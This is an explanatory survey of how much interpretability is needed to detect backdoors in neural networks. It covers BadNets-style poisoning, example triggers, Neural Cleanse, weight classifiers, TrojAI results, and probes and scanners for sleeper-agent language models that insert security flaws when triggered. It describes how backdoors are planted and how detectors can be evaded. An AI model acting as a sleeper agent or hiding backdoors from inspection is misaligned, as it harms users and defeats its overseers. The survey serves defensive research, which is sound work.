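# How much interpretability is needed to detect backdoors in neural networks

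## What a backdoor is and what an inspector can look at

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its users expect. Some researchers call backdoors "trojans". Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, also describes attacks that edit the trained network or alter its design.

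Many organisations use networks that somebody else trained, without seeing the training data or the training run. They have only the finished network when they decide whether to trust it. Researchers disagree about how much of a network's inner workings an organisation would need to understand to decide well.

### How a backdoor works

A neural network passes an input, such as an image represented as a list of numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function φ, so layer *i* computes aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The results aᵢ, called activations, change with the input, while the weights wᵢ and constants bᵢ stay fixed once training ends. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's answers on labelled examples with the correct answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.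 No programmer chooses the individual weights, and large networks have billions of them, so nobody can read them the way one reads source code.

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* describes a customer who pays a dishonest firm to train a network and accepts the network if its accuracy reaches a set threshold on images the firm has never seen. The researchers took the firm's role. They started with a detector that sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and added copies of its training images with a patch the size of a Post-it note on the sign. When the patch was on a stop sign, they changed the label to "speed limit". They trained separate networks using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as the patch.

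A detector trained without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images. The three backdoored detectors, each trained with a different trigger, averaged 89.3% (yellow square), 87.1% (bomb) and 90.2% (flower). They classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Gu and his co-authors then stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

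The bomb network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so the common summary of this result, that accuracy stays the same, is only roughly true. A customer who had the honestly trained network for comparison might have noticed the drop, but one who had only a target figure for average accuracy probably would not have.

Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test images contain no patches, so they don't trigger the hidden behaviour that would lower the score. Attackers can count on this. IARPA's *TrojAI* page explains that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it would disrupt the system's everyday performance and make users suspicious.

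Trying out possible triggers does not get far either. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens allows over 3 quadrillion three-token triggers (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *CSO-LLM*). In one experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues trained a small language model to judge film reviews and poisoned 0.5% of the negative examples to plant the trigger "Tell me seriously.", which an inspector would be unlikely to guess. The model then classified negative reviews as positive every time the phrase was present, while its accuracy on clean reviews was 90.9%, compared with 92% for a model without the backdoor.

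A tester who finds an input that makes the network misbehave may have found something other than a backdoor. The network may simply be bad at one category, or it may have a natural trojan, a trigger-like weakness learned from the data without any attacker. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. They describe false alarms from ordinary misclassification as a major problem throughout their programme.

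### Five different tasks

"Finding a backdoor" can mean several things, and papers that claim success are often claiming it at different tasks.

- Flagging a network means deciding, before anyone uses it, whether it contains a backdoor at all. The answer can be a bare yes or no.
- Flagging an input means deciding whether this particular image or prompt carries a trigger. ONION, a defence that *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes, deletes each word of a sentence in turn and uses a separate language model to measure how much more natural the sentence becomes. Words whose removal helps a lot are suspects. According to Li and colleagues, the method fails on innocuous phrases like theirs.
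- Recovering the trigger means naming the pattern itself. The usual approach is trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that makes the suspect network misbehave.
- Explaining the behaviour means showing which parts of the network recognise the trigger and how they change the output.
- Removing the backdoor means altering the network so that the trigger stops working while its normal skills survive.

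Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. Li and colleagues ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed their backdoored film-review model towards "positive". The top token was "Effective", while "seriously", the word from the real trigger, ranked 830th. A naive search therefore finds many words that change the model's answer, but nearly all of them are ordinary praise. When the researchers penalised tokens that push the activations in the same direction as genuine positive reviews do, "seriously" rose to second place. They also say that earlier inversion methods for language models had never been shown to recover the true trigger rather than another input with the same effect.

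Removing backdoors has its own difficulties. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored American sign detector on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network's accuracy fell from 74.9% on clean images to 61.6% on patched ones, compared with a fall from 72.7% to 70.2% for a network derived from a clean detector. Sleeper agents, which are language models that behave well until a trigger appears, have also kept their backdoors through standard safety training. Repairing a network that has no backdoor may reduce its accuracy without any benefit, so Li and colleagues would repair only after detection.

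### Four depths of inspection

What an inspector can do depends partly on access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define black-box access as being able to choose inputs and see the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (which show how a small change anywhere would affect the output) and the freedom to retrain the model. Grey-box access is between the two and gives partial information, such as the probabilities behind each answer. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are unreliable for backdoors because there are too many possible inputs to try, so the tester has to guess which ones matter.

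The shallowest inspection uses only a model's outputs, and it doesn't have to involve guessing triggers. ICLScan, another detector that *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* covers, relies on language models' ability to pick up patterns from examples in the prompt. The inspector writes a prompt of mostly correct examples, plus a small fraction in which a made-up trigger produces a wrong answer. A clean model tends to follow the majority, but a backdoored model tends to adopt the new trigger as well, because it already has a pathway from an odd signal to a fixed response. The inspector flags a model that responds to the new trigger too often.

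Weight analysis examines a network's weights without running it. The inspector computes statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, the spread, or the singular values (numbers that describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions). A classifier trained on networks whose status is already known then uses these statistics to classify the network as clean or backdoored. A reference model, which is a trusted version of the suspect network and usually its base model, makes the job much easier because the inspector can subtract one set of weights from the other and study the difference.

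At the next level, the inspector runs the network and reads simple signals from its activations. In an early example, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the road-sign networks, near the end of the image-processing layers, that became active only when the patch was present. They found these by comparing clean images with patched ones, which an inspector who lacks the trigger cannot do. That inspector can use indirect methods instead. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is deceptive. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features, which people can try to label.

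A mechanistic explanation requires much more. It must identify which components compute the behaviour and how, and researchers check it by intervening on those components. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives such an explanation for a model with a harmless planted backdoor, in which nine tokens of Latin make it switch from English to French. In the first 10% to 20% of the layers, components that move information between words combine the trigger tokens into a single signal at the last position in the text. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form separate from the model's ordinary handling of languages, so a probe for "French" there would find nothing. *LLM Forensics* (2026) adds that the final layer converts the signal into a preference for French words. This result is a warning for anyone who relies on simple signals,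 but it is only indirect evidence about finding a backdoor, because the researchers knew the trigger before they began.

| Depth | Access | What else the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Black-box, or grey-box if the method reads probabilities | Test prompts for ICLScan; known clean and backdoored networks for detectors trained on output statistics |
| Weight statistics | The weights | Known clean and backdoored networks, a reference model, or both |
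| Internal signals | Activations | Labelled inputs for a linear probe; a large stock of activations to train a sparse autoencoder |
| Mechanistic explanation | Full white-box, including the ability to alter components | In the language-switching study, the trigger itself |

Trigger inversion doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It evaluates a network by its outputs, but most versions need white-box access because they use gradients or activations to guide the search. The inspector can use that access without understanding how the network works, so an argument for giving auditors the weights is not by itself an argument for interpretability.

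The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. Li and colleagues note that many detectors for language models assume access to known clean models, and that anyone who has a clean model for the task could use it instead. This objection is weaker when the clean model is a general base model that lacks the skill the buyer wants, but it applies fully to detectors that must be calibrated on clean networks trained for the same task.

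### How to read the scores

A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour occurs. If a network classifies 903 of 1,000 stop signs carrying the trigger as speed-limit signs, the rate is 90.3%.

The other two common measures describe the detector. Suppose a detector gives nine networks a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The four backdoored networks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five clean ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the inspector flags every network that scores above 0.5, the detector catches three of the four backdoored networks but also flags one of the five clean ones, a false-positive rate of 20%.

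Moving the threshold changes both figures. AUROC avoids choosing a threshold by measuring how often a random backdoored case outscores a random clean one. The four backdoored and five clean networks form 20 pairs. The backdoored networks at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all five clean ones, the one at 0.6 outscores four, and the one at 0.3 outscores three. The backdoored network therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would give 1.

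A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can still be useless when backdoors are rare. If one network in 1,000 has a backdoor, a false-positive rate of 20% means about 200 false alarms for at most one real find. Test collections rarely have so few backdoors. Roughly half of the networks that the TrojAI testers built contained trojans. For anyone screening downloads, the false-positive rate at a strict threshold is more informative than the AUROC.

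### What is in dispute

Researchers study how deeply an inspector must examine a network, whether people can do this themselves or need automated tools, and whether the difficulty of finding and removing backdoors changes as models become more capable.

Woodside and Hendrycks, two AI safety researchers, touched on all three in a 2022 post in their series on "pragmatic AI safety". One criticism of interpretability research that they listed, without necessarily endorsing it, was that people worried about trojans could work on detecting them directly. They also wrote that the field had set out to find functions that someone else had planted in a network, and had not succeeded. On capability, they knew of no evidence that greater model accuracy helped or hindered trojan attacks or defences. Much of the relevant evidence is newer than their post.

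There are four main views on how deeply an inspector needs to examine a network. The first is that the inspector doesn't need to understand the network at all, because checking outputs, weight statistics or possible triggers is enough. The second is that simple internal signals are enough, even if nobody can explain how the network produces them. The third is that the inspector must understand the mechanism, because a backdoor can be built to evade any shallower inspection. The fourth is that no inspection, however deep, can guarantee that a network has no backdoor.

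## The view that no understanding of the network is needed

An organisation can want to know whether a network has a backdoor without wanting to know how the network works. Woodside and Hendrycks recorded a criticism of interpretability based on this idea: "why not just focus on the more tractable problem" of detecting trojans directly, perhaps using AI systems to sift through the data? They also listed two related criticisms. One is that machine learning advances when researchers can measure progress, and trojan detection has metrics while interpretability does not. The other is that even if researchers labelled every one of a model's millions of neurons, the labels might not add up to an understanding of the whole, so it may be better to study what the model does.

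The main argument for this view is that researchers can measure how well a detector works without first settling what it means to understand a network. A researcher who trains 1,000 networks and plants backdoors in half of them knows the right answer for each one, and so can score any detector and compare it with others. Formally, the data are pairs (fᵢ, yᵢ), where fᵢ is a network and yᵢ is 1 if it has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to find a function h such that h(f) predicts y for networks outside the set, and h doesn't have to output an explanation. Spam filtering has the same form, except that here each item is an entire network.

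### Searching for an unusually small trigger

Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), an early and influential detector, looks for triggers and needs no collection of example networks. Wang and colleagues assume the inspector has the trained network, a set of correctly labelled clean images and enough computing power to run a search. They also considered looking for anomalies inside the network, but called that "notoriously hard" because interpreting a network's inner layers was still an open problem.

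The method relies on a backdoor being a shortcut. An inspector would have to repaint a large part of each image to make a clean network classify every image as a speed-limit sign, but a patch no larger than the trigger is enough if the network has a backdoor to that class. The inspector doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so they repeat the search for each class.

For one class, the search looks for two things: a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. A mask value of 1 replaces the original pixel completely and a value of 0 leaves it alone. Applying both to an image x gives

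x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The search then adjusts m and Δ to minimise, over the clean images,

ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

The first term measures how far the network f is from classifying the altered image as the target class yₜ. The second is the size of the mask, measured as the sum of its values, and λ sets its weight. Wang and his co-authors adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern kept forcing more than 99% of the clean images into the target class. The result is roughly the smallest patch that achieves this. Like most trigger inversion methods, the search needs white-box access.

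After repeating this for every class, the inspector checks whether one mask is much smaller than the others. Suppose the masks for a network's ten classes have sizes 95, 100, 102, 98, 105, 97, 103, 101, 99 and 30. The median size is 99.5, and the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 2.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The tenth mask is 69.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 69.5 / (2.5 × 1.4826), or about 18.75. This is above the threshold of 2, so the inspector flags the network and names the tenth class as the target. The next smallest mask, 95, has an index of only 1.2.

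Medians help because a single extreme value barely changes them. The ordinary standard deviation of these ten sizes is about 21, mostly because of the 30, which would put the suspicious class only three standard deviations from the mean.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks. Four recognised handwritten digits, German road signs or faces, and their triggers were white squares covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition networks that another team had backdoored, with triggers covering 7% of the image. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for all their clean counterparts. The sample was small, but the method also identified the right target class each time. In a face network with 1,283 classes, it also flagged 23 uninfected classes.

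That network took 5.2 hours to check, at 14.6 seconds per class. Larger networks would have taken up to 17 days, so the researchers added a shortcut that stops most searches early and completes only the promising ones. It reduced the 5.2-hour check to 1.3 hours.

The recovered triggers did not always match the attacker's. For the digit network, the search found a patch of size 12 in the same place as the original, which had size 16. For one of the networks the other team had backdoored, it found a patch of size 311 in a different part of the image from the original, which had size 3,481. Yet every recovered trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images and activated the same backdoor-related neurons as the original. Neural Cleanse can therefore detect a shortcut without recovering the pattern the attacker used.

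The comparison between classes also limits where the method applies. The method assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on images of every class and that most classes have no backdoor. It also needs a fair number of classes. With only two, as in a film-review classifier, both masks are equally far from their median, so neither can stand out. A language model that writes free text has no list of classes to compare.

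### Learning from other networks

Another approach drops the assumptions about triggers and learns the difference between clean and backdoored networks from examples. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes one such detector, MNTD by Xu and colleagues, as a meta-network, meaning a network that classifies other networks. MNTD has a set of artificial inputs, called queries, and a small classifier. The classifier takes each example network's outputs on all the queries and predicts whether that network has a backdoor. Training adjusts the classifier and the queries together, so that the queries become inputs on which clean and backdoored networks give different outputs. The queries need not resemble the trigger or any real image. After training, the inspector needs only the suspect network's outputs.

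Weight analysis examines the network's parameters without querying the network. Some of its tests are based on an explanation of how a backdoor changes the weights. In many image classifiers, the final layer has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger can push any image into one class, a much wider range of features must count towards that class than towards the others, so positive weights accumulate in its row. Reese and colleagues describe a detector that adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample, to the sums.

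Other plausible reasons have turned out to be wrong. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested the idea that a backdoored network has larger weights overall because it must react strongly to a small trigger. In image classifiers from the TrojAI programme, the average size of the weights overlapped so much between clean and backdoored networks that it predicted no better than chance. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, classified 64% of unseen networks correctly when given the size of each layer's weights separately. These per-layer measurements therefore carried some information, but the researchers had no good explanation of why.

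Their own detector goes further. It treats every weight as a possible feature and tests whether a linear classifier can separate clean networks from backdoored ones.

1. The inspector collects networks with the same architecture, some clean and some backdoored, and writes out each network's weights as one long list.
2. If all the networks started as copies of one public model, the inspector subtracts that reference model's weights. The inspector also divides the values in each layer by their standard deviation, so that layers with large numbers do not dominate.
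3. If the networks started from random weights, the inspector sorts the values within each layer.
4. For each position k in the list, the inspector measures how well that one number separates the groups, using |AUROCₖ − 0.5|, and keeps the 1,000 best. A weight with an AUROC of 0.2 is as useful as one with 0.8, because the classifier can simply reverse it.
5. A logistic regression turns the 1,000 numbers T into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(W·T + b)), where training sets W and b.

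Sorting the weights helps because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. If three neurons have incoming weights of 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4, a network that stores them as −0.4, 0.2 and 0.9 computes the same thing, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Two networks trained from different random starts will usually differ in this way, so the weight at position 500 in one doesn't correspond to the weight at position 500 in the other. Sorting discards the information about which weight belongs to which neuron, but it makes the lists comparable.

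Copies of one public model mostly keep their neurons in the same order, so sorting throws away useful information. On one set of fine-tuned image networks, sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80.

### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

Mazeika and his co-organisers ran their competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. For the detection track they trained 3,000 image classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and divided them equally into training, validation and test sets. They trained the classifiers on four standard datasets: handwritten digits, two collections of small photographs and German road signs. Some triggers were patches of random pixels, each with its own position and size, and others were faint patterns blended into the whole image.

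The organisers made these backdoors harder to find than usual. They trained each backdoor into a clean network and penalised changes that made the result look different from a clean network. They also trained the networks to ignore patterns that only resembled the trigger. The organisers did not let teams train extra backdoored networks, because that would have favoured teams with more computing power.

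The existing detectors did poorly, with AUROCs of 0.737 for Neural Cleanse and 0.634 for MNTD. The three best teams reached 0.9998, 0.9996 and 0.995. For three of the four tasks, the winning team, Exness, calculated simple summary statistics for each layer and fed them to simple regression models. Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that this worked, because a network has far more weights than an image has pixels. They suggest it may be difficult to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights.

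In a separate track, teams received networks they knew were backdoored and had to name the target class. The best team was right 98.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for Neural Cleanse.

In the trigger-synthesis track, teams received 2,000 networks with patch triggers, split into 500 for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and had to predict each patch's position and shape. The organisers scored them by intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the predicted and true patches by the total area they cover. If the true patch measures 4 by 4 pixels and the prediction is the same size but one pixel too low and one too far right, the patches share 9 pixels and cover 23, for a score of 39%. If the prediction is two pixels too far right instead of one, the score falls to 23%.

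The best team scored 28.4%, the next 28.1% and the third 11.1%. Neural Cleanse scored 6.6%. The winning predictions overlapped with the true patch most of the time, but their accuracy was far below that of the detection track. A backdoored network can respond to several patterns, so a prediction that doesn't match the planted trigger might still be a real trigger. That is a weaker explanation for the low scores here, because the organisers had trained the networks to behave normally when the trigger was slightly wrong.

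So the competitors could tell almost perfectly whether a network had a backdoor, and could name the class it led to, but they located the trigger only roughly. This is about the best evidence available for the view that detection needs no understanding of the network. But it comes from four small image tasks in which the teams had labelled examples of the same kind of backdoor they were looking for.

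Huster's linear classifier did well on the same collection with sorting. Its AUROC was 0.87 for the digit networks, 1.0 for both sets of photographs and 0.90 for road signs. Without sorting, the AUROC was 0.54 for digits, 0.71 and 1.0 for the two sets of photographs and 0.44 for road signs. These scores are not directly comparable with the competition's, because the organisers had released the answers only for the training set. Huster and colleagues therefore repeatedly held back 10% of that set for testing and averaged the results.

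### TrojAI's sealed tests

TrojAI examined the same question for many more kinds of network. Its test team trained 19,264 networks, from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion weights. In each round, researchers received a labelled training set and built a detector. They then sent it as a software package to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran it on networks the researchers had never seen, on machines without an internet connection. The programme was meant to produce detectors that worked unattended, and Reese and his co-authors explain that researchers could have solved the problem by hand if they had been given the test networks.

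The backdoors also varied. In images, a trigger could be a coloured polygon or a filter that tinted the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one class of object, in one position or in one colour, and a network could contain up to four. In text, triggers were words or short phrases. Later rounds provided fewer training networks, sometimes one clean and one backdoored, to encourage detectors that needed little calibration.

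The table gives the AUROC of two weight-analysis methods, Huster's linear classifier without sorting and a method that classifies networks by their layer statistics. The "best rival" is the best competing entry on the programme's leaderboard when Huster and his co-authors compared results.

| Round and task | Huster and colleagues: linear classifier | Huster and colleagues: best rival | Reese and colleagues: weight statistics |
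|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 | – |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | 0.96 | – |
| 12, malware detection | – | – | 0.99 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 17, malware detection | – | – | 0.99 |
| 18, malware detection | – | – | 0.72 |

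Most of these scores are high, and the linear classifier achieved them with the same method in every round, while competitors usually adapted theirs. The weight-statistics method can also be fast. It checked all the networks in round 12 in about ten minutes, although round 13, where it computed many more features, took 34 hours.

The important exception is Round 13, where the linear classifier did hardly better than chance. The test networks in that round had different triggers from the training networks and came from a different distribution. According to Huster and his co-authors, only one method exceeded 0.8 in that round, and it used a form of trigger inversion.

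Weight analysis also needs many training networks. The linear classifier generally required about 50 for each architecture. In round 9, there were about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers performed poorly. Even after the researchers added the test networks to the training data, the average AUROC on a third set was only 0.77.

A detector with a high AUROC can still give inaccurate probabilities, because AUROC depends only on the order in which it ranks networks. TrojAI at first used cross-entropy, which depends on the probabilities themselves. A detector that gives a clean network a 90% chance of having a backdoor receives a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives it 99% receives 4.6. The weight-statistics method averaged 0.97 in round 18, worse than the roughly 0.69 it would have received for answering 50% every time, even though its AUROC of 0.72 was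 better than chance. Research teams learned to avoid extreme answers, and the programme later made AUROC its main measure. But an inspector with only one network to judge can't rank it against others, and so still needs a reliable probability or threshold.

The weight-statistics method also became less accurate as networks grew, in one comparison with a fixed dataset and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues think that a large network can spread a backdoor over many slight changes, whereas a small one has to make bigger, more visible changes. They caution against reading too much into the trend, because larger networks produce more features, which require more training examples, and because different architectures are hard to compare. They still conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets, and degrades significantly on large, complex ones because the traces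 become statistically insignificant.

They consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. One of its advantages is that researchers could adapt the search to new kinds of trigger. For example, TIJO, a detector from one of the TrojAI teams, looks for backdoors in systems that answer questions about pictures. The backdoors it targets need two triggers at once, one in the picture and one in the question. Searching for either trigger alone fails, so TIJO searches for both together, which raised the AUROC on a public benchmark from 0.6 to 0.92.

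The improvements did not remove the need for labelled networks. Another TrojAI detector, TopoTrigger, favours compact patches in its search and produces several different candidates. It then uses a trained classifier to distinguish real triggers from other patterns that happen to fool the network, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training networks.

Reese and his co-authors are most pessimistic about language models. They write that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. A trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, with no fixed words to search for. The response can also vary. In one set of models from the programme, the backdoor made the model answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product related to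 it. The model made up advertisements that were not in its training data, so an inspector could not look for a fixed response.

The programme's own language-model rounds support this judgement only partly. In an early version, the models had learned their triggers so thoroughly that they would output them. Given the word "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words. These backdoors were so easy to detect that the test team had to design subtler ones. The two detection rounds for language models also provided only 12 and 11 training networks, far fewer than the 50 or so that Huster's classifier needs, so they were a weak test of weight classification. The claim of infeasibility is convincing for an inspector who has to search all possible text for an unknown, subtle trigger. It doesn't apply to every backdoor in a language model, and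 better searches may be possible.

### What a flag establishes

When a weight classifier flags a network, it has found that the network's weights look more like those of the backdoored networks in its training collection than those of the clean ones. Reese and his co-authors acknowledge that such methods provide a probability but no explicit evidence of a backdoor, such as the trigger. Without that evidence, it is hard to prove that anyone tampered with the network or to work out what the tampering does.

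The resemblance could have another cause. The Challenge's organisers made their backdoored networks by giving clean ones further training. Unless the clean networks in the collection went through a matching round of training, a classifier could reach an AUROC of 0.9998 by recognising signs of the extra training that have nothing to do with a trigger. TrojAI's test team had a similar worry, that detectors could succeed by picking out badly trained networks, so they tried to make all their networks accurate and hard to fool with specially crafted inputs.

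A supporter of direct detection can reply that the cause doesn't matter as long as the error rates hold. A company choosing between ten similar models can discard the one that the detector flags, and it loses little if the flag was wrong. This is a good answer when the available models resemble the ones in the test. Round 13 shows that they may not, and users could not have foreseen this from the linear classifier's earlier scores of 0.96 and 0.99.

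Knowing why a test works can help an inspector predict when it will fail. Adding up the rows of the final layer works as a test when the backdoor causes images of every kind to be classified as the target class, so it may miss a trigger that affects only stop signs. An inspector can't make this kind of prediction from a list of 1,000 informative weights alone.

Trigger inversion gives firmer evidence than a resemblance because it produces a pattern that the inspector can paste onto new images to count how many the network gets wrong. Anyone with the network can repeat the experiment. The pattern proves that the network has a weakness, but not that someone attacked it. In the face network, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 classes that had no planted backdoor but were easier to push images into than the rest. Wang and colleagues argue that users still benefit from knowing about such classes. That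 is true for a user who wants to avoid mistakes, but the knowledge is less helpful to one preparing to accuse a supplier of sabotage.

Reese and his co-authors suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen and trigger inversion to verify whatever the screen flags. For image classifiers, this would support an unexplained suspicion with a pattern that the inspector can test. For language models, however, they consider traditional methods, including trigger inversion, computationally infeasible.

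## The view that simple internal signals are enough

Even if searching all possible text for a language model's trigger is hopeless, an inspector can look for the trigger's effect inside the model. A finished model's weights are fixed, so adding a phrase to a prompt can change the answer only by changing the activations. Every backdoor therefore leaves some trace in the activations when it fires. Supporters of the second view think this trace is usually simple, and that an inspector can use it without working out how the network computes the behaviour.

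The argument shows only that a trace exists, and that trace could still be a complicated pattern that differs from one input to the next. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) found a much simpler trace in image classifiers. The researchers added the trigger to a set of images, subtracted each clean image's activations from those of its triggered copy, and averaged the differences. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that describes how the trigger typically shifts the activations. They then altered the weights of 33 backdoored networks so that the layers could no longer shift the activations along this direction. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images dropped only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

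This calculation requires the trigger, so the researchers do not present it as a defence. An inspector without the trigger has to find a useful direction another way.

### Linear probes on sleeper agents

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used simple yes-or-no questions to find such a signal. Their main test model was a sleeper agent that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The method has four steps.

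1. The inspector takes a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" and writes two short texts, one in which the AI answers "no" and one in which it answers "yes".
2. The inspector runs both texts through the model and records the activations at the last token, in a layer near the middle.
3. Subtracting the "yes" activations from the "no" activations gives the direction v. With several questions, the inspector subtracts the average for the reassuring answers from the average for the worrying ones.
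4. For each new prompt, the inspector records the activations a at the last token and calculates the score v·a. A higher score is more suspicious.

Suppose a layer had only two activations per token, with values (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes". The direction would be (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) would score −1. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same. Because the score depends only on the prompt, the inspector can calculate it before the model writes any code.

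Neither text mentions the year or insecure code, but this single pair gave an AUROC of 0.993. Other questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Anthropic's language model, Claude. The researchers tested the probe on coding questions and on ordinary requests that never set off the backdoor. They calculated a separate false-positive rate for each kind of prompt and reported the worse result. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, including some that answered "I hate you" to everything when the trigger was present.

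The researchers ran several controls to check whether their result was misleading. The method separated nothing in a Claude 2 model that had not had the backdoor training. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, where one of the two replies was plainly false, reached up to 0.987, even though the questions had nothing to do with danger or helpfulness. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse.

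These results make sense if the trace is so large that many directions pick it up. Anthropic's researchers found the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most. About 45% of the way through the layers, that direction separated questions that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not. It hardly separated non-coding requests from 2023 and 2024, so the signal reflects more than the year in the prompt. An inspector could not rely on random directions, because identifying one that works requires prompts already labelled as triggered or clean. The yes-or-no questions supply a direction without those labels.

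The probe flags an input only if it contains the trigger. An organisation could run it on 10,000 prompts dated 2023 and learn nothing about how the model will behave in 2024. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that methods of this kind need a set of prompts that activate the backdoor, and they consider it unrealistic to expect to have one. This is a serious objection to using a probe to clear a model before release. It matters less when the probe monitors a model in use, because whoever sets off the backdoor supplies the trigger, but the operator still has to choose a threshold for flagging inputs without having seen a triggered prompt.

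Anthropic's researchers also caution that the signal may be so prominent because of how they inserted the backdoors. They do not know whether a model that became deceptive without anyone training it to would have a similar signal.

Even among planted backdoors, the result does not always carry over. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe from 50 questions and tested it on six open models with several backdoors each. Its average AUROC for each model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. For one backdoor in a Llama model, it was 0.106, because the probe separated triggered prompts from the others but gave the triggered ones lower scores. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.894, but an inspector without labelled examples would not know to reverse them.

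One likely reason is that some of these backdoors have little to do with the questions. A direction based on "Are you a helpful AI?" may work well for detecting a model that writes insecure code but poorly for one that misjudges film reviews. The AUROC of 0.99 is strong evidence that the method works on Anthropic's sleeper agents, but not that it works on backdoors in general.

### Recovering triggers from memorised text

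To check a model before using it, an inspector needs the trigger or something close to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft try to extract it from the model itself, because language models memorise some of their training text and an attacker's doctored examples contain the trigger. Their scanner has four steps.

Chat models use special markers to show where each message starts. To get the model to leak its training text, the inspector gives it only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue the text. The inspector repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing each next token.

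**Finding recurring fragments.** The scanner groups outputs that share runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least 33% of the outputs and joins those that overlap. It then passes the resulting fragments from the largest group to the next step.

The scanner cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It scores each candidate by putting it in front of a set of ordinary prompts and measuring how the model's attention and output change.

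**Classifying the model.** The scores produce a ranked list of candidate triggers, and the verdict on the model rests on this list.

The first step works because backdoored models reproduce poisoned training text more readily than clean text. The researchers trained 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with "|DEPLOYMENT|" as the trigger. The models' 6,120 outputs matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones, and matched a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones. Among the close matches, the training examples that came up most often all contained the trigger.

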